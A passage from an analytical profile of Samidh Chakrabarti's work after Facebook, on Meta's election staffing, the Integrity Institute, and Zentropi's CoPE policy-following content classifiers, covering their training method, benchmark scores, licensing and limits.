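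Staffing figures from the same summer support his general worry, but they are often misread. *The New York Times* reported that more than 300 people from across the company had worked on the 2020 election and that roughly 60 now focused mainly on elections, as excerpted in Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Accountable Tech called this an 80% cut, but other staff still split their time between elections and other projects, and a midterm takes less work than a presidential election in a pandemic. The company-wide election group was also different from the 300 or so people in Civic Integrity.

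The change in access to Zuckerberg may have mattered more. Four employees told the *Times* that he no longer met weekly with the people working on election security, who now met with Nick Clegg, the president of global affairs. Clegg managed Meta's relations with governments. Integrity staff had long complained that the company's policy side could block their proposals, and now they reached Zuckerberg through the executive who ran it.

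Meta has since moved further from the 2020 approach. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and stop demoting posts there that fact-checkers had rated false. It replaced the program with Community Notes, which users write and rate. The company also relaxed some content rules and began showing people more political content again. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American elections after those changes.

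### The Integrity Institute and Groq

By the time Chakrabarti criticized the midterm plans, his former colleagues had created an organization where people could make such arguments outside any one company. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, and Sahar Massachi launched the Integrity Institute in October 2021. It brings together current and former platform safety workers to develop shared ideas and good practices for the industry. It can publish advice without an employer's approval, but it has no power over what platforms show in users' feeds. Katie Harbath, who had run Facebook's outreach to politicians, also worked with the institute. A press profile quoted on Election Law Blog called her the highest-ranking former Facebook executive there.

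Sources differ on Chakrabarti's position at the Integrity Institute. The institute's own biography lists him as chair of the board, while the Stanford biography lists him on the advisory board. Neither is dated, but both list him as founder of a company in "stealth mode", meaning one that has not yet made its product public, so they can't be many years apart. The institute is the better authority on its own board. He may have been an adviser before he became chair, or the Stanford page may use a looser term.

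After leaving Facebook in 2021, Chakrabarti worked at Groq before starting his own company, though neither his Stanford biography nor the institute's page gives dates for the job. Groq designs chips for running AI models and is unrelated to the chatbot Grok. The heading on the institute's page lists him as a founder, but the text below still lists him as Groq's chief product officer, probably because someone updated only the heading. In his Stanford biography, he describes the work as leading development of "a novel AI computing platform", and the institute's page adds that he was "bringing responsibility" to its core. Neither explains what that meant in a product whose main purpose is to run other people's models quickly.

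## Classifying content by a written policy: the Stanford fellowship and Zentropi

After Facebook, Chakrabarti also became a non-resident fellow at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, a role that fellows hold alongside a main job elsewhere. His biography on the center's website lists the fellowship among his spare-time activities. According to the biography, he was helping to get the center's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies "off the ground", but it gives no details or start date. He was a fellow by 29 January 2024, when he published an article with another fellow, Dave Willner. Stanford's website still listed him in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that he is still active there, because the page also describes his company as being in stealth mode, long after it released its first model. Willner's own fellowship has ended, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Dave Willner*.

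Willner had worked more directly on content rules than Chakrabarti had. He started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and eventually became head of content policy. He later led community policy at Airbnb and, at OpenAI, trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. He and Chakrabarti declared equal contributions on their main research paper and tossed a coin to decide whose name went first.

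### The January 2024 article

Content classification means assigning a piece of content a label, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Platforms usually did this with software trained on large numbers of posts that people had labelled. When the policy changed, people had to relabel posts and retrain the software. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) instead described using a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. The platform gives the LLM its written policy and a post, and the LLM returns a label, so the platform can change how posts are labelled by editing the policy.

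They found that ordinary policy documents worked badly because LLMs tended to "lose the plot" in long instructions, so most of the article is advice on drafting, with a hate speech policy as the example. The policy starts by defining its terms. Its protected characteristics include race, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but not profession, hobby or political party. Without such a list, they warned, an LLM may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group.

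The policy then defines four categories. HS0 is text that mentions no protected group, or mentions one only neutrally or positively. HS1 covers planning or threatening crimes against a protected group, HS2 covers dehumanizing a group or wishing it harm, and HS3 covers hateful language inside a passage that isn't hateful as a whole. Willner and Chakrabarti compared the categories to sieves, because a post that fits one category doesn't pass through to the next. They advised putting the most common category first, which usually means starting with what the platform allows. They also advised moving a category up if missing it would have serious consequences, and putting a narrow category before a broader one that contains it.

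If a post urges people to smash the windows of every dentist in town, the LLM should label it HS0 and stop, because dentists are a profession and the post mentions no protected group. A separate policy on violence might still prohibit the post. If the targets are shops owned by a religious minority, the post doesn't qualify for HS0 and fits HS1, which includes threats to property. The LLM should label a news report quoting that threat HS3.

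Within HS1, the exclusions come before the inclusions. Most posts don't belong in any given category, so the authors thought it helped to rule out the near misses first. They based this advice on their own experiments but published no measurements. They also admitted that such documents are onerous to maintain and can be so repetitive that people struggle to read them. That is a drawback if users are supposed to be able to read the rules that govern them. Even the authors' own example mistakenly lists an exclusion about unprotected groups among the inclusions.

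General-purpose LLMs also cost too much per decision and were too slow to check posts in real time, and better drafting could not solve either problem. Willner and Chakrabarti proposed building smaller LLMs that only interpret content policies.

### How CoPE learns to follow a policy

They built one at Zentropi, the company they co-founded. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) marked the company's second birthday in early November, so it was founded around November 2024. Zentropi is a public benefit company, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its models, called CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), are steerable classifiers, meaning the user supplies the policy and can change it without retraining the model.

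The release date of the first model, CoPE-A, is uncertain. *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide from ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools, gives the date as July 2025. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1*, published in October 2026, says the original release was "almost two years ago". An earlier version may have preceded the one in ROOST's guide.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues explained the method that December in *CoPE* (2025). They started from Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they estimated was about 1% of the size of the leading models. Given a policy and a text, CoPE-A outputs a single character, 1 if the policy's criteria apply and 0 if they don't. It writes out no reasoning, which saves time and money. The team reported a response time under 200 milliseconds on a data-center chip, but they also wrote that anything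 slower than 100 milliseconds can't support real-time filtering, so it is unclear whether CoPE-A met their own standard.

The harder problem was getting the model to use the policy at all. An LLM has already learned roughly what hate speech looks like, so it can score well without following the policy. The solution was contradictory example training, in which the same post appears several times with different policies and opposite labels.

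The correct label for the post "You speak such good English for someone from there" is 1 under a policy that prohibits slights based on nationality, and 0 under a policy that prohibits only violent threats. A model that ignores the policy will give the same answer both times, so it must get one wrong. Across thousands of such cases, a model can do well only by following the text of the policy. The researchers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as harassment and drug sales, and four stricter or looser versions of each. For some subjects they also made small edits, like removing one group from the protected list, to train the model to pick up on details.

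This only works if each policy gives a clear answer, and the researchers tested for this with a procedure they called binocular labelling. They had an LLM reword a policy without changing its meaning, then used an AI moderation tool to label the same posts under both wordings. They reviewed only the posts where the labels differed, clarified the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels almost always matched.

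Binocular labelling saves a great deal of human work, but if the moderation tool, which ran on GPT-4, gave a post the same wrong label under both wordings, nobody checked it. Some of the "correct" answers that CoPE was trained on and later tested against may therefore be GPT-4's mistakes.

### Measuring accuracy

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the policy. Recall is the share of policy-breaking posts that the classifier flags. A classifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything, at the cost of terrible precision, so researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

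F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the paper's own hate speech test, CoPE-A had a precision of 89% and a recall of 93%, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 91%. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, had an F1 of 87%.

The F1 scores don't show that the two models tend to make different kinds of mistakes. In a batch with 100 hateful posts, CoPE-A would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 11 harmless posts, while GPT-4o would catch 78 and wrongly flag about two. F1 gives both kinds of error the same weight, but a platform that worried more about silencing people than about missing abuse could reasonably prefer GPT-4o. CoPE-A's lead also disappeared on Ethos, a hate speech dataset that other researchers had built, where both models scored 84%. The paper presents this result as a sign that CoPE-A can handle unfamiliar policies. That is fair, but the result also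 suggests that CoPE-A had some advantage on the paper's own test.

CoPE-A did worst on harassment, with an F1 of 73%. Nearly a third of the posts it flagged did not break the policy. GPT-4o scored 30% because it missed five of every six violations. The authors didn't know whether their data was inconsistent or whether harassment is harder to judge. Chakrabarti had called policing political harassment an open research problem in 2018, and his own model's results suggest it still was.

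### CoPE-B and later releases

Zentropi released a second generation on 27 May 2026. The text version, described in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, builds on Google's newer Gemma 4. It has 25 billion parameters but uses fewer than 4 billion of them at a time, which keeps it fast. It can also take in 32 times as much text as CoPE-A, so a platform no longer has to squeeze a long policy into a few pages. The company tested it on policies and posts that it had kept out of the training data. These are the F1 scores, with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, for comparison:

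| Subject | CoPE-A | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Toxic speech | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from toxic speech and violence. It tied or lost on the other five subjects, and leaving out toxic speech alone would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead. Zentropi could argue that steerability matters most for toxic speech, because its policy defines toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility toward other people in the conversation. On that subject, GPT-5.4 caught every violation but flagged so much else that its precision was only 41%, as you would expect if it applied the everyday meaning of "toxic".

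The score on sexual content fell from 0.95 with CoPE-A to 0.81 with CoPE-B, almost entirely because CoPE-B over-flagged. It caught more violations than CoPE-A, but precision dropped from 98% to 69%. Zentropi advised users to write a policy that better matches their own labelled examples. That may well work, but it leaves customers to fix a problem the older model didn't have.

Zentropi also sells CoPE-B-A4B-MM, a version that handles images and video, which had a slightly higher mean of 0.82. In October 2026 it added CoPE-B-S1, which can check a post against up to 26 policies at once. Earlier CoPE models had to run separately for each policy. When an LLM is asked several questions together, its answer to one can affect its answer to another. Zentropi trained the new model to keep its answers independent, but still suggested re-running uncertain cases one policy at a time before taking serious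 action.

The company has also created a benchmark for steerability. CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, just below GPT-5.4 at 0.777 and well above CoPE-B at 0.634. Zentropi had presented steerability as the main improvement in CoPE-B, released in May, but that model scored below gpt-oss-120b, a free OpenAI model, at 0.724. The price difference is harder to dispute than the benchmark scores. Zentropi lists CoPE-B-S1 at one cent per million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process, and GPT-5.4 at $2.50. Cost, one of the two obstacles that Willner and Chakrabarti identified in 2024, has largely gone. Speed has improved too. ROOST ran its own tests of CoPE-B and found that it took well under a second per decision on ordinary hardware, even with a long policy.

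### Communities and their own rules

Chakrabarti and his co-authors hope that cheap, steerable classifiers will change who governs online speech. A subreddit or a Discord group can't afford moderation systems like Facebook's, so it often uses tools built around someone else's definitions. With CoPE, it could write its own policy and have software enforce it. People could then become "participatory citizens" of their communities, as Chakrabarti and his colleagues put it, instead of just users.

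Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has shown early interest. It put CoPE-A and then CoPE-B on its own servers to evaluate them, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*. But this is a trial, and Wikimedia has its own engineers. CoPE-B needs a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few volunteer moderators own, so most small communities would depend on a hosted version and its prices.

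A more basic objection is that accuracy doesn't make a rule legitimate. In many communities a handful of moderators write the rules, and CoPE would enforce them just as accurately even if every other member opposed them. The authors accept that their technology can't settle what people should be allowed to say. They argue that it makes the question harder to avoid, because a platform can no longer blame technical limits for inaction or inconsistency. This is a good answer, but it would not have helped much with Trump's "looting" post in 2020, where the dispute was over Zuckerberg's judgment and his power to decide. CoPE also gives no reasons for its labels, so a user who wants to appeal has little to argue against. The authors planned to add explanations and to feed the results of appeals back into the system.

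Chakrabarti's team at Facebook also did much that CoPE can't do. The model can't check claims against facts the user hasn't supplied. For example, it could catch the false claim that Brazil's 2018 vote had moved to October 8 only if the policy gave the real date. And because it classifies one post at a time, it can't find a network of fake accounts that spreads harmless messages.

Censors could use CoPE as easily as communities can. The authors raised this risk, citing a finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to remove disfavored speech with machine learning. They proposed a license that prohibits mass surveillance, although they recognized that it would be hard to enforce. They released CoPE-A under a license of this type, but Zentropi switched to Apache 2.0 for CoPE-B because it wanted every AI-powered platform to have access. Apache 2.0 permits almost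 any use, and the company only lists surveillance among "discouraged uses". Although a determined censor would probably have ignored the old license, and could turn to alternatives such as the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which also apply a policy that the user writes, Zentropi gave up the only concrete safeguard its founders had proposed just months earlier.

Language coverage is a bigger gap, given Facebook's history in Myanmar. CoPE-A was trained and tested only in English. The paper acknowledged that this leaves people working in other languages to choose between an untested system and less effective tools, and promised to expand coverage. Five months later, Zentropi still described CoPE-B as optimized for American English and listed other languages as future work.

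*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) argued that small changes in a policy's wording can make an LLM's labels inconsistent. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite this as a reason to train a specialized model, but specialization has not removed the problem. Zentropi advises customers who move from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to revise their policies, because the best phrasing may have changed. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) reported that software that rewrites policies had raised F1 by an average of 8.4% on already mature policies. The company thinks drafting policies is now the slow part of the job, and one of CoPE's developers made the same argument in *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, published by Tech Policy Press.

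Automatic rewriting makes drafting easier, but it can add clauses and exceptions as well as rephrase sentences. A community that accepts the changes without reading them may end up with a different rule from the one it agreed on. Another mode of the tool also corrects the labels. It raised F1 by 11.2% when Zentropi scored it against the corrected labels, so some of the gain may come from the label changes themselves. Zentropi argues that a label can only be right or wrong relative to a particular policy, so the two have to change together. That is true, but it also means that a high F1 score shows only that the policy and the labels agree.

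Outsiders can't easily check any of these scores. The 2025 paper noted that no benchmark existed for steerability and invited other researchers to create one. Zentropi then built its own, and academic researchers have also begun to publish tests in which the rules change. ROOST praised the company's openness about CoPE-B's results, but said in the same post that safety teams still lacked reliable benchmarks for comparing models, and that letting users bring their own policies made the problem harder. In June 2026, Zentropi's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Content Classifiers That Follows Your Policy*, listed no public datasets. Anyone can download CoPE-B and try it on their own posts, but they can't rerun the test on which it beat GPT-5.4.
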